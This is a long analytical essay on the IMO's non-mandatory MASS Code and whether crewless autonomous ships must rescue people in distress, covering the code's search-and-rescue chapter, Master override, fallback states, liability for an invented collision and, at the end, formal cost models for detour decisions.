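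The ship's safety certificate has a tick-box for each chapter of part III, so a port inspector could at least ask about an empty one. An empty box beside "Search and Rescue" could mean that the Administration waived the chapter, or that an ordinary crew performs the task under ordinary rules. To find out which, the inspector would need to read the attached record, which lists authorised deviations.

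### What chapter 21 requires for search and rescue

Chapter 21 takes up less than a page. Its goal is to ensure that the duties and tasks of search and rescue "are fulfilled", and it begins by repeating that the Master should comply with SOLAS. Three practical requirements follow:

- The ship and its remote operations centre should have a ship-specific plan and procedures that enable the Master to assist people in distress.
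- People should be able to use the rescue equipment on board safely whether or not a crew is present.
- The ship should be able to accommodate rescued people safely until it can deliver them to a place of safety.

The expected performances for the accommodation requirement are that survivors should have information and a way to communicate with a remote operations centre, and that they should have access to any arrangements provided for their safety.

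In an earlier draft described by Halog, the plan was a functional requirement, while equipment and accommodation were only expected performances, a lower rank. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the International Association of Classification Societies, still reproduced that arrangement in February 2026. By May, equipment and accommodation had also become functional requirements. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) doesn't explain the change. An expert's review of part III against the IMO's guidelines for goal-based rules may have prompted it.

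The change strengthens Halog's conclusion, drawn from the draft, that the IMO expects a crewless ship to retrieve and shelter people, not just relay a distress signal. An owner can no longer argue that a good written plan satisfies the main requirement and that the other requirements are details.

Under the new arrangement, the equipment requirement has no expected performances of its own, so a ship automatically satisfies "all" of them. The accommodation requirement has two, and a ship could satisfy both with an intercom, a notice in several languages and an unlocked door. Neither covers heat, drinking water or the number of people. The phrase "any arrangements provided" even allows a ship to provide none. A competent Administration would presumably judge the ship against the functional requirement itself and refuse to approve an unheated storeroom. But it would have to set its own standard,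 and another Administration might set a lower one.

The equipment requirement also covers only equipment "provided on board" and doesn't specify what the ship must carry. A footnote helps to fill this gap by referring to the SOLAS rule on recovery plans and to IMO guidance on recovery techniques and cold-water survival. A net over the side may be usable without a crew, but only by someone strong enough to climb it. Under the manning chapter, remote operators shouldn't be given tasks they can't perform safely and effectively from shore, and lifting an unconscious person over the rail is plainly such a task. The Administration would then have to insist on machinery that can do it, require a crew, or accept a ship that can rescue only people fit enough to climb aboard.

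### Noticing that someone needs help

Chapter 21 covers what happens after the Master knows of the distress. The Code does not expressly require the autonomous navigation system to recognise a person in distress.

The navigation chapter calls for situational awareness "for the purpose of ensuring safe navigation". A system that ignored a swimmer 400 metres off the beam could still satisfy that wording, because the swimmer is no danger to the ship. Software for remote operation should recognise and help prioritise emergencies, but only those "occurring on board". The alert chapter's examples concern faults in the ship or the remote operations centre, such as lost redundancy or a system about to exceed its limits.

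Other rules cover some of this. COLREG requires a lookout by sight and hearing, and SOLAS has its own requirements for distress radio. Under the Code, a remote control station should be able to monitor the communications its ship receives, and the centre should be able to communicate with third parties, a term defined to include persons in distress. A centre that can't hear a spoken Mayday received by its ship would therefore fall short of the Code. But the Code has no test for recognising a flare, a shout or waving arms, and the final version did not close the gap in standards for sound that observers had noticed in the February draft.

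Even if a camera records the flare, the image may not reach the operator ashore. When the link weakens, the ship should send its data in an order of priority set in advance in the concept of operations. The Code doesn't specify that distress signals come first. If the owner ranks engine readings above camera images, the operator may receive oil-pressure data but no image of the flare before it burns out.

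### A human Master and the limits of the software's authority

Section 8.7 contains the strongest restriction on the software. The human Master, who stays responsible in every mode of operation, should have the means to intervene when necessary. Those managing the ship should be able to supervise and override the system, understand its outputs and verify its decisions. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand a situation before they take control. Experiments will have to show whether people ashore can do this reliably, but the Code at least makes it a design requirement.

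Under the navigation chapter, the autonomous navigation system should not be able to use or modify a voyage plan without the Master's approval, and it should alert the Master when circumstances make a deviation necessary. A detour to a liferaft would normally change the plan, so the software can propose a rescue but the Master decides whether to attempt it. This fits SOLAS well, since the reasons for refusing to go depend on human judgement.

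Requiring the Master's approval for a detour works badly when the link to the ship is down. If the system identifies a raft then, the Master can't approve a detour, and the software has no authority to make one. The Code provides that people should "always" be able to take over the autonomous functions, but a broken link makes that impossible, so another provision requires the ship to enter a fallback state when necessary. A designer could ask the Master to approve a conditional plan before departure, under which the ship would approach any confirmed raft and wait nearby if the link failed. The text seems to permit this, though it doesn't mention it. IMO records that the committee also decided at its May session that separate provisions on delegating the Master's tasks were unnecessary for now. It therefore remains unclear how far a Master may decide on a rescue in advance.

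### Fallback states and the edge of the operational envelope

A ship's response when it enters a fallback state should be predefined and testable, and it should avoid harm to human life, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment until normal operation resumes. The designer must assess the risks of each fallback state beforehand, and no fallback state should create an "intolerable risk".

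"Avoid harm" most naturally means the ship shouldn't injure anyone. A ship that holds position two miles from a raft does no harm in that sense, although the people on the raft may die. So a ship could enter a fallback state that satisfies this paragraph and still fail to rescue them.

A rescue can also take the ship outside its envelope. For example, a ship approved to operate up to 40 miles offshore in waves of up to 2.5 metres might receive a distress call from 45 miles out, where the waves are 3 metres high. If it goes, it leaves its envelope and should enter a fallback state, which might mean stopping at the 40-mile line. The Master could override the system if the remote controls still worked there. Designing for the rescue from the start would be much better. The envelope should already describe the ship's uses and its limits in different modes, so an owner could include a rescue mode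 with wider limits and test it. The Code does not require this, and an owner who wants quick approval has some reason to keep the envelope small.

The ban on intolerable risk gives a programmer little help because the Code defines such risk circularly, as a level that is neither negligible nor tolerable. The February draft had at least referred to individual and societal risk. A programmer needs a figure, such as a maximum probability of striking a small boat per thousand hours, and the owner and the Administration will have to agree on one themselves.

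### Explanation, control, bias and records

Under the principles in Chapter 10, software should be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes", but the stated purpose is to give the relevant staff an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A company could probably show all of that for a neural network without being able to explain why it classified one particular raft as driftwood, which is the explanation an investigator would want.

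The code is more concrete about controllability. Operators should receive accurate and timely information, and be able to check the system's behaviour at any time and override it within a time that minimises "risk and disruption to ongoing operations". The navigation chapter adds that the override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. A rescue disrupts ongoing operations, so designers should weigh the risk to life far more heavily than the disruption when deciding how quickly an override takes effect.

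The code's provision on bias is a single sentence saying that designers should prevent "unintended bias", with no definition or test. The provision matters for rescue because a detector trained mostly on pictures of yachts and orange lifejackets may miss an overcrowded grey inflatable whose passengers have no lifejackets. SOLAS requires ships to help people regardless of nationality or status, and such a detector could in effect discriminate without anyone intending it. To show they had prevented this, engineers would need to report detection rates separately for different kinds of craft and people.

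The Code's rules on records are among its most useful parts. The ship's systems should log enough data to reconstruct its operations completely, including automated decisions, and keep it for at least 30 days. Investigators and the Administration can ask for this data. Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS suggested giving port and coastal states the same access, but the final text doesn't mention them. A coastal state that found an empty dinghy would therefore have to rely on its own investigators' powers or ask the flag state. It would also need to act quickly, because if a body washed ashore six weeks after a ship passed, the company could already have deleted the images and still have met the 30-day minimum.

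### No order of priority

The Code does not rank life, environment and property. Several provisions list what the ship should protect, but the order varies and some lists omit people.

| Provision | What it lists, in order |
|---|---|
| 4.15, definition of hazards | Human life, health, property, the environment |
| 7.1, risk assessment | Persons on board, the environment, the safety of the autonomous ship |
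| 8.4.3, fallback response | Human life, other ships, infrastructure, the marine environment |
| 8.4.4, fallback states | Human life, the marine environment, other ships, infrastructure |
| 9.1, system design | The autonomous ship, human life, the marine environment, other ships, infrastructure |
| 10.3, software | Shipping, human life, the marine environment |
| 16.4.3, collision avoidance | The autonomous ship, other ships, the marine environment |

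The order in paragraph 9.1 is probably not a ranking. If it were, it would put the ship ahead of the people it might run down, which no government is likely to have intended. The Code only supplements the treaties, so the priority they give to saving life over preventing pollution still applies. For other conflicts, the owner and the Administration agree on the criteria for evaluating the ship, and they could choose a different ranking for each design.

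The omissions are more serious. Under paragraph 16.4.3, the system should have a means of acting in accordance with COLREG, in good time and based on an assessment of the risk. Expected performance 3 adds that the action shouldn't lead to another situation with an intolerable risk to the autonomous ship, other ships or the marine environment, but it doesn't mention persons. People on another ship are indirectly protected, since what endangers a ship usually endangers everyone on it, but swimmers, divers and workers on offshore platforms are not.

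Suppose an autonomous ship can avoid a tanker by turning either way, but one turn takes it through a group of swimmers and the other takes it within 300 metres of a reef. A program that contained only the risks listed in expected performance 3 would treat the reef as a risk but not the swimmers. Turning through the swimmers would breach COLREG's requirement of good seamanship, but someone could die before the breach was established. Designers should add people to the list themselves, preferably as a hard constraint.

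The risk assessment has a similar weakness. Paragraph 7.1 refers to risks affecting "persons on board", and a crewless ship usually has none. The paragraph could easily have included people outside the ship. An Administration still has good grounds to demand that the assessment cover them, because the wider definition of hazards includes any threat to human life.

### Survivors on a ship with no Master aboard

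Although the Master may work ashore, paragraph 14.2.1.12 calls for the Master to be on the ship whenever "crew or persons" are aboard, to keep them and the ship's operations safe. This makes sense when technicians spend a week aboard, but little sense when the ship picks up survivors from a liferaft while the Master is in an office hundreds of miles away.

Read literally, the paragraph means that a ship no longer conforms to the Code after a successful rescue. The Code allows one Master to replace another during a voyage, so a new Master could board by helicopter or from another vessel. That might be worthwhile on a long passage to a place of safety, but it can't happen in the first few hours.

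The literal reading also conflicts with chapter 21, which says survivors should be able to communicate with a remote operations centre. That provision would have little point if a Master always had to be with them. A more reasonable reading of "persons" in the manning chapter is people on board for the ship's own business. Similarly, when determining which of its provisions apply to a ship, SOLAS disregards people whom the Master was obliged to rescue (Article IV). The drafters could remove the doubt by adding "other than persons rescued at sea". Until they do, a cautious owner could cite the paragraph as a reason to stand by a raft and wait for someone else to rescue the people in it.

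### From June 2025 to a binding code

At its 110th session in June 2025, the Maritime Safety Committee planned to finalise a non-mandatory code and gather experience with it before writing a binding one. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* that the revised road map approved in 2025 aimed for a mandatory code in force on 1 January 2032. A working group met from 29 September to 3 October 2025, mainly to settle issues about the human element, and the committee adopted the non-mandatory Code at its 111th session in May 2026.

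According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, the committee will use its 112th session, due in December 2026, to work on a framework for the "experience-building phase", during which states test the non-mandatory Code. Work on the mandatory version and a new SOLAS chapter would follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030.

These dates may slip. In May several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, IMO reports. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, though it may revisit that date. Six specialist sub-committees, including the one for navigation, communications and search and rescue, have to contribute, but the working group ran out of time in May before preparing specific requests to them. It also didn't get to the framework for the experience-building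 phase.

The December session's draft tasks include specifications for a shared data repository and a reporting template with the data fields that states should fill in. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form. The choice of fields will largely determine what the negotiators know about rescue in 2028. They would need to know how many distress alerts ships received, how long it took before a person made a decision, how many people were recovered, and which cases the sensors missed but others later discovered. If the template covers only collisions and equipment failures, the negotiators will have almost no operating evidence for improving chapter 21.

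## Legal and philosophical arguments: must a ship without a crew rescue people?

The MASS Code is voluntary, and a flag state can waive the code's rescue chapter. Whether a state may register a cargo ship with no cabins, no galley and no way to get anyone out of the water therefore still depends on the older treaties. Their drafters never considered such a ship, so lawyers have had to argue from the purpose of the duty to rescue, and philosophers from the reasons for having one.

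Few people argue that a ship without a crew has no duty to rescue people. In *The International Duty to Assist People in Distress at Sea*, Mandrioli (2020) reports that the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, surveyed states on the question. Most, including Canada, France, Germany, Singapore and the United States, replied that the duty could apply to such a ship, but they disagreed about how much it would have to do.

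### The argument for a lower standard

Supporters of a lower standard argue that a Master must do only what can reasonably be expected. Pulling people out of the water and caring for them takes a crew, so these supporters conclude that the Master of a crewless ship need not recover anyone and fulfils the duty by reporting where the people are. Halog finds versions of this argument in the work of the maritime lawyer Henrik Ringbom, a position paper from the Comité Maritime International and a 2017 article by Veal and Tsimplis.

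States have reached this conclusion in two ways. One is to define "assistance" by what the ship can do. Under a British industry code from 2019, which Mandrioli quotes, the ship's technical capabilities define the duty "and not vice versa", so a Master who can only send a message complies by sending it. Germany and the United States took a similar position in the survey. Malta instead said that the lack of a crew could be an excuse for not assisting. On Malta's view, the Master is declining to go to people in distress and must log the reason under SOLAS, whereas on the first view a Master who sends the message has fulfilled the duty and has nothing to explain.

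The lower standard is partly reasonable, because ships have always differed in what they can do for survivors. A coaster with five crew can't offer the care that a cruise ship can. Submarines are a more extreme case. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, recall that Germany argued at the Nuremberg trials for special treatment of submarines, which carry few people, have little space and depend on staying hidden. The law on what submarines must do for survivors has historically been unclear. But submarines are cramped and hidden for military reasons, whereas the owner of a cargo ship leaves out cabins to save money.

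The argument also has a gap, because the reasonableness test in Article 98 of UNCLOS does not excuse a ship that comes across a swimmer.

### A duty to be able to rescue

Halog bases an answer on the flag state's duty under Article 98, which lawyers class as an obligation of due diligence. The state must take all necessary and appropriate measures, but it doesn't guarantee that every rescue will succeed. Rescue is impossible without preparation, because someone has to stock the food, maintain the equipment and train the people before a call comes in. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to interpret and perform a treaty in good faith, and a reading that let them skip the preparation would deprive the duty of any effect. Halog concludes that a duty to rescue implies a duty to have the capacity for it, which could put an unprepared flag state in breach even before an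 emergency.

He also cites the *Cap Anamur* case, in which an Italian court in Agrigento held that the duty is so fundamental that states can't depart from it even by treaty. It would be strange if a shipyard could then remove the duty by the way it designs a ship.

Mandrioli reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that the law's flexibility is meant for the Master, who has to weigh the weather, the ship and the condition of the people in the water, usually in a hurry. A government approving a design has time to deliberate and isn't responding to a particular emergency. If it approves a ship that can only send messages, it decides in advance, for every future Master of that ship, that nobody will be taken aboard. Such a Master may be blameless for leaving people behind, but that doesn't by itself excuse the government.

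This answers Malta's excuse fairly well. A Master whose engine has failed is unable to go to the rescue. If designing a ship without the means to rescue people counted as the same inability, the owner of an ordinary crewed ship could escape the duty by leaving its rescue equipment ashore.

The capacity argument is weaker on how much capacity a ship needs. Halog shows that making no preparation at all would defeat the duty, but this implies only that a state must require some preparation. A ship that carried floodlights, a loudspeaker and a dozen liferafts it could drop by remote control would have prepared for rescue, and might keep a hundred people alive without taking any of them aboard. To argue that a ship needs a stocked shelter, Halog relies on his reading of "rescue" and on the January 2026 draft of the MASS Code. The final Code supports him more strongly than the draft did, but a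 state that wanted to do less could reply that governments chose to make the Code voluntary.

Proposals differ on how much rescue capability a crewless ship should have. France told the survey that states should authorise crewless ships to sail only if they can recover people and protect them on board, with cabins and food. Mandrioli agrees, and adds that the requirement would do little harm to owners if states imposed it while few such ships existed. Finland suggested that a crewless ship might have to take part in rescue operations other than recovering people from the water, and that this would count as assistance. Tsimplis (2023), in *Designing Norms for Autonomous Ships*, describes the policy objective as making the ship available to stranded people as a "refuge platform". This requirement is modest, but a smooth steel hull with no ladder would not meet it. He argues that developing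 rescue equipment depends on clarifying how autonomous ships will discharge the duty, and suggests that the law could place the duty on the owner or controller of a ship that has no Master.

The stakes depend on how many other ships are available. Buğra points out in *Considerations on assistance and rescue at sea* that the global search and rescue system relies heavily on merchant cargo ships. If ten of them pass a remote stretch of ocean each week at even intervals, people in a liferaft wait at most about 17 hours for the next one. If eight of the ten become crewless and can't take anyone aboard, and the other two are evenly spaced, the longest wait rises to 84 hours. The International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF) insists that autonomous ships must be able to rescue people, in response to an IMO working group that had called for more discussion of whether these ships need to provide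 only "limited assistance".

Halog accepts that shelter and boarding equipment would cost money, but argues that purely commercial considerations can't prevail over a humanitarian duty. This is right about a Master who doesn't want to lose a day, but slightly too simple for ship design. Due diligence is a standard of reasonable effort, and it doesn't require every coaster to carry an operating theatre. A state can legitimately consider cost when deciding how much equipment to require, but cost can't justify requiring none.

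### Does leaving the crew ashore save more lives?

A defender of crewless ships could accept all this and still argue that they protect life overall, because seafarers who work in an office ashore aren't at risk of drowning. Mandrioli takes the point seriously. Having fewer people at sea puts fewer at risk, but it also leaves fewer to help those in trouble.

Suppose that c seafarers die each year on a fleet of crewed ships, and that the fleet saves r other people a year. If the crews leave and the ships can still carry out a share k of those rescues, the yearly change in lives saved is c − (1 − k)r. If c is 30 and r is 50, 20 more people would die each year if the ships without crews couldn't rescue anyone (k = 0), and 10 fewer would die if they could still carry out 60 percent of the rescues (k = 0.6).

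These numbers are invented, and Mandrioli and Halog don't estimate the real ones. But c doesn't depend on k, because keeping the crew ashore protects the same number of seafarers whether or not the ship can pick anyone up. The seafarers' safety is therefore no argument for leaving out the rescue equipment, unless the equipment made crewless ships so expensive that owners kept sending crews to sea. An owner would need figures to show this.

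Fewer people may need rescue as merchant ships begin to sail without crews, since some of the people these ships save are other merchant sailors. Mandrioli doubts that the need will shrink much, because migration by sea shows no sign of a consistent decline and other crewed activities will continue. Removing crews would also make seafarers safer while putting fishermen, migrants and yacht crews in more danger. Sparrow and colleagues describe the same transfer of risk in naval warfare, where robots may protect a navy's own sailors but leave enemy and neutral sailors in the water.

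### Why rescue is owed

Lawyers usually ground the duty to rescue in humanity and reciprocity. Galani (2025), in *Human rights obligations in maritime search and rescue*, refers to solidarity, and notes that the duty has become more demanding and controversial as the number of people at sea has risen. On grounds of humanity, a drowning person has a claim on anyone who can help without excessive risk or hardship, whereas reciprocity makes rescue part of a bargain in which I stop for you because you, or someone like you, would stop for me.

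Sparrow and colleagues give the most detailed account of these reasons, although their subject is war. Under the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, the parties to a naval battle must take "all possible measures" afterwards to find and collect the shipwrecked. If only robots are nearby and they can't help, the possible measures may amount to nothing. The philosophers give four reasons why navies should accept the duty and equip their robots for it:

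- Anyone at sea may end up in the water. An expectation of rescue is worth a great deal to those who need it and costs the others little, so everyone who goes to sea has an interest in keeping it up.
- Families need to know whether a missing person is alive, and to bury their dead.
- Abandoning people without hope is a separate wrong, whether or not help would have reached them.
- A sailor in the water has stopped being a combatant, and rescuing him recognises that he is a human being in need.

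Sparrow and colleagues consider several objections. One is that mines and torpedoes can't rescue anyone, and nobody complains about that. They reply that a mine destroys itself when it attacks, while many naval robots will still be there afterwards, and that until recently no vessel without people aboard could have helped. Another objection is that a robot is only a tool, and tools have no duties. Sparrow and colleagues answer that the humans who send it do have duties, and need a tool that lets them carry those duties out. A third is that rescue equipment would make a robot slower, more expensive or less reliable. They accept that it might, but say that moral limits on war often have such disadvantages.

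They conclude that designers should give vessels above a certain size at least some ability to help, and describe three levels: detecting survivors and reporting their position, launching liferafts and other flotation devices, and taking people aboard. In 2017 they suspected that the third was still beyond the available technology. Halog calls boarding devices and stocked emergency spaces "well-achievable", though he cites no trial and accepts that an uncrewed ship can't provide active medical care.

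### Ships that will never need rescuing

Seafarers share an interest in a mutual duty to rescue because any of them might need rescuing. For a seafarer, accepting the duty is worthwhile when pB > qC, where p is the chance of needing rescue, B is the value of being saved, q is the chance of having to help someone else and C is the burden of helping. B is so large that even a tiny p is enough. On a crewless merchant ship, p is zero, so the owner would take on the burden of rescuing others with no matching benefit, and self-interest favours staying out of the arrangement.

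Shipowners can't easily escape the duty to rescue by arguing that a ship without a crew will never need rescue in return. Owners of crewed ships seldom needed rescue themselves, but the law still made them bear the delay. Nor has the duty ever depended on repayment. The 1910 Salvage Convention extended it to enemies, and ships must rescue people in a rubber dinghy even though nobody expects those people to rescue a tanker one day. Reciprocity helps explain how seafarers came to accept the duty, and perhaps why they still do so willingly, but the duty of a crewless ship has to rest mainly on humanity.

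The concerns about families and abandonment apply no matter who is aboard the rescuing ship. They also make help somewhat valuable even when the ship can't recover anyone. People on a raft who watch a ship pass half a mile away may lose hope in a way they wouldn't on an empty sea. A ship that stops, lights the water and lets an operator speak to them helps them even before a helicopter arrives. The point about enemies matters less on a merchant route.

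Part of the naval argument is stronger when applied to commercial ships. Sparrow and colleagues observe that the usual excuse for not attempting a rescue, the danger to the rescuers' lives, has less force when a vessel has nobody aboard. A navy can still object that losing the vessel would reduce its military capability. A shipping company would lose only the ship and its cargo, which is a poor reason to let someone drown unless the ship is full of oil and about to hit a reef, where a spill would cause wider harm.

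Sparrow and colleagues also assume that the duty to rescue is ordinarily a small burden, since most vessels seldom have to attempt a rescue. This assumption is weaker for crewless ships. A crewed ship already has bunks, food and people, so a rescue mostly takes time. The owner of a crewless ship would have to buy that capacity in advance for every ship, including those that never meet anyone in distress. If the equipment cost $1 million per ship and a fleet of 200 ships saved 20 extra people over its working life, each life saved would cost $10 million. Owners might reasonably ask to pay into a common rescue fund instead. That could work near a coast, but helicopters and lifeboats have limited range, and in mid-ocean a passing cargo ship may be the only help available.

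### Judgement on the night or rules in advance

A ship that can rescue people still needs someone or something to decide that it should. Wills (2026), in *SAR review*, writes that the world has relied for generations on the skill, judgement and professionalism of seafarers. The best reason to keep relying on them is that distress takes forms nobody has listed. A small boat motoring in slow circles may be fishing, or its only occupant may have fallen overboard. An officer who grew up around fishing boats might notice that it has no net in the water and suspect an accident.

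Rules fixed in advance have advantages over an officer's judgment. They apply the same way at any hour, and a charterer can't change them with a phone call. Governments can examine them before a life depends on them, and they still work when the link to shore is down.

However, Sparrow and colleagues think that the rule-writers' distance from the sea matters more than a remote operator's. A sailor knows that he may need rescuing next year, while an engineer who designs a crewless vessel has little personal reason to care whether anyone stops. They urge designers to imagine being adrift themselves, which is a useful way to test a detour limit. Someone who sets the limit at 30 minutes should be able to say that it would still seem reasonable if they were on a raft 40 minutes away.

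In *Autonomous Navigation and International Law*, Mandrioli asks whether the principle of "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, should apply to shipping. Under this principle, an autonomous weapon is lawful only if people meaningfully control it. Even for weapons, lawyers disagree about whether the principle has become binding and on what legal basis. Mandrioli suggests that a remote human controller might satisfy it at sea, while ships that operate without direct human oversight raise questions about compliance.

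The comparison with weapons is only partly sound. Campaigners want people to control weapons so that a machine doesn't choose whom to kill. Turning a ship towards a raft involves no such choice, and if the software has mistaken a drifting container for a raft, the ship is delayed by an hour. A decision to sail on may leave people to die and can't be reversed later. A flag state could therefore reasonably let the software begin a rescue but reserve any refusal for a person. This would fit the Master's duty to log a refusal, but it wouldn't work in every case, because a ship that turns towards one raft may be leaving another, and a loaded tanker can't turn just anywhere. The MASS Code would also require the Master to approve such detours before departure.

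Mandrioli raises the possibility that the programmers of a fully autonomous ship could count as its Master. In his 2020 article, he argues that the essential feature of a Master is command, wherever he or she is, so a remote operator can qualify. A programmer fits this description badly. He or she may have finished the code three years earlier, for sixty ships, and can decide how ships should respond to distress calls in general but will never receive or answer a particular call.

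### Owner, flag state or IMO

Somebody still has to choose the rules the ship follows. The owner knows the ship best and pays for every detour, so it should be consulted, but it should not decide alone. A Master may not refuse to help in an emergency because of the cost, but Mandrioli worries that the owner's commercial interests can limit what the ship is able to do from the time it is built.

The flag state has the better claim, because Article 98 is addressed to it. But owners can choose their flag. If France refused to authorise a ship without cabins while Malta accepted the missing crew as an excuse, an owner could save money by registering in Malta. A state that insisted on rescue equipment could lose ships to one that didn't, without making people in the water any safer.

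Common minimum rules from the IMO would remove most of that incentive. But a mandatory code is unlikely before 2032, and negotiators tend to settle on what the least willing governments will accept. The IMO should probably set the minimum, with flag states testing each design against it and owners free to exceed it. People in small boats are represented in these negotiations only through bodies such as the IMRF, so governments should publish the detour limits and detection thresholds they approve.

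### One collision and several kinds of responsibility

Deciding whom to blame is much harder when software is navigating a ship than when a Master sails past a raft. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an invented collision.

A crewless cargo vessel is under remote control. The operator ashore sees that it is on course to hit a crewed ship, but the link fails before she can send a command. The vessel detects the loss and switches to autonomous operation. Its collision-avoidance system combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and echo-sounders, and uses a neural network to classify obstacles. It is raining hard, and the poorly maintained camera lenses are covered in salt. The engineers trained the network to cope with poor images, but not ones this poor. The network fails to classify the other ship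 in time, so the vessel doesn't turn. The other ship's crew expect the vessel to follow COLREG. They can see its position, course and speed on a tracking display, but not what it is about to do, and they realise too late that it won't turn. The ships collide. Several of the crew die, and a large amount of fuel spills into the sea.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. In the story, the failed link, the dirty lenses, the network's limits and the converging courses were together enough to produce the collision. Had the lenses been clean, the other conditions would probably not have been enough, so the poor maintenance was a cause. By the same test, the failed link and the manufacturer's decision that the system was safe to install were also causes.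 The test doesn't rank these causes. It also applies to the software, which can cause a death without being to blame for it.

Legal responsibility requires more, because to win a negligence claim the families must show that somebody owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the deaths, and that this harm was within the scope of the duty. On moral responsibility, Porter and colleagues hold that an outcome is morally attributable to someone who helped cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Others may fairly blame that person only if he or she also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

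| Who or what | Part in causing the collision | Legal question | Moral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications provider | The link failed | Did it maintain the service properly? | Could it have prevented and foreseen the failure? |
| Remote operator | Sent no command | Did she breach any duty that she could still perform? | Not to blame for the missing command; perhaps for not warning the other ship |
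| Owner | Left the cameras dirty | Did it inspect and maintain them? | It could have had them cleaned, and the danger was foreseeable |
| Vessel manufacturer | Judged the system safe to install | Was the product defective, or the manufacturer negligent? | Could it have foreseen how serious the network's limits were? |
| Camera manufacturer | Supplied cameras vulnerable to salt | Did it allow for conditions at sea? | Could it have foreseen the build-up? |
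| Software company | Supplied a network that failed in these conditions | Did it allow for foreseeable weather? | Could it have tested for worse images? |
| The software | Failed to classify the ship | None; it isn't a legal person | None; it can't choose to act otherwise |

Any of the humans and companies might bear part of the responsibility. Porter and colleagues suppose that the families win against the vessel manufacturer, in negligence or under product liability law. They note that tracing the software's failure to one person could be extremely complicated, so a claimant's lawyer may prefer to argue about the cameras. The trial may then focus mainly on the dirty lens, even if the network was the more dangerous fault.

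### Blaming the nearest person

A claimant can easily sue the remote operator, because she is an identifiable employee and was the last human who could have prevented the collision. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a person who absorbs the legal liability for failures elsewhere in a system, and "moral crumple zone" for one who absorbs the blame. They cite the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge the Uber division that ran the car, despite well-documented engineering failures.

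The MASS Code's rule that the Master is always responsible could put the Master in the same position. The rule is good if the Master can do the job. Porter and colleagues propose that a responsibility attached to a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable in practice and compatible with the holder's other duties. A Master who oversees three ships and gets eight seconds' warning can't fulfil this responsibility. Calling the Master responsible anyway doesn't make the ship safer, and it may protect the people who gave them the job.

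### When the choice was written down

In the invented collision, the network failed in conditions its makers hadn't prepared it for, and nobody chose for the ship to hit anyone. But suppose a company sets a maximum detour of 30 minutes and a man dies 35 minutes away. Someone at the company chose that limit on a known date and probably explained it in writing. That person controlled the setting and could easily have foreseen what it might do. Under the conditions that Porter and colleagues propose, it is easier to assign moral responsibility for this death than for most machine-learning failures.

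Causation can be harder to prove when a ship fails to rescue a man than when it hits him. The ship didn't put him in the water, and his family would need to show that he would still have been alive when it could have arrived. If he could have survived for two hours and the ship was 35 minutes away, they have a good case. If three ships passed and any one of them could have saved him, each ship's failure to stop was necessary for his death, so no owner can escape liability by blaming the other two.

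The family may still have little legal recourse. The 1989 Salvage Convention protects the owner from liability when the Master breaches the duty to assist, and courts in common law countries are generally reluctant to make anyone pay for failing to help a stranger. Tsimplis suggests placing the duty on the owner or controller, which would help because the family could then sue the company that chose the limit.

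### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a claimant has to prove that the defendant's ship or product caused the harm, but not that anyone was at fault. The main argument for it is that the families in the collision case would otherwise have to find out whether the mistake lay with the owner, either manufacturer, the software company or the handling of a telephone bill. If the owner had to pay because its ship ran into another, the families would receive their money and the owner could argue with its suppliers afterwards. The owner can insure against the risk and has the most control over how the ship operates. It also gains from sending a ship to sea with nobody aboard, so in fairness it should pay when that ship kills people who gained nothing. Making the owner pay would reduce the temptation to blame the operator.

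Shipping already has a model for this. In many countries, international conventions make a shipowner strictly liable for pollution from spilled oil, with some exceptions and usually up to a limit. The people who clean up the fuel in the collision case might therefore recover their costs without proving fault, while the families of the dead seafarers would ordinarily have to prove it, a difference that is hard to defend.

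Under strict liability, an owner who must pay regardless of fault may come to treat deaths as an insurance expense, and a payment doesn't establish who did wrong. Strict liability would also be a poor rule for failures to rescue. A ship that hits somebody is easy to identify, but dozens of ships may have been within a day's sailing of a man who drowned. If each owner were strictly liable for his death, owners would have a reason to avoid waters where people get into trouble, or to fit cameras that detect less.

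An intermediate rule would suit rescue better. Porter and colleagues mention a British regulation under which the owner of a ship that breaks COLREG commits an offence even without a guilty state of mind, but has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. Governments could apply the same rule to an autonomous ship that passes someone in distress. That person's family would have to show that the ship passed close enough to help but did not do so. The owner would then have to show that it had fitted suitable sensors, tested them on people in the water, set a defensible detour limit and given the Master a working way to override it. The owner holds nearly all of that evidence, so it is reasonable to make the owner produce it.

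## Formal models: the duty as a rule, a limit or a cost

An owner who has to defend a detour limit in court must explain how the ship's software weighed a chance of saving someone against the cost of turning back. Engineers can write that comparison by scoring every outcome and adding up the scores, forbidding certain outcomes, ranking the ship's goals, or writing rules in which one duty overrides another. Anyone can check the resulting formulas before the ship sails, but the four methods can lead to different decisions in the same emergency.

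In an invented example, a crewless cargo ship receives an alert that may come from a raft with four people in it. If the alert is real and the ship sails on, a crewed ship will reach the raft later, and each person will have a 43 percent chance of dying, for an average of 1.72 deaths. If the alert is real and the autonomous ship diverts, each person's chance of dying falls to about 23 percent and the average to 0.93 deaths, so diverting saves 0.79 of a life on average. Diverting costs $40,000 in fuel and lost time, whether or not there is a raft.

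### A price for every outcome

A weighted cost function assigns one number to each possible action a:

J(a) = w₁L(a) + w₂E(a) + w₃C(a)

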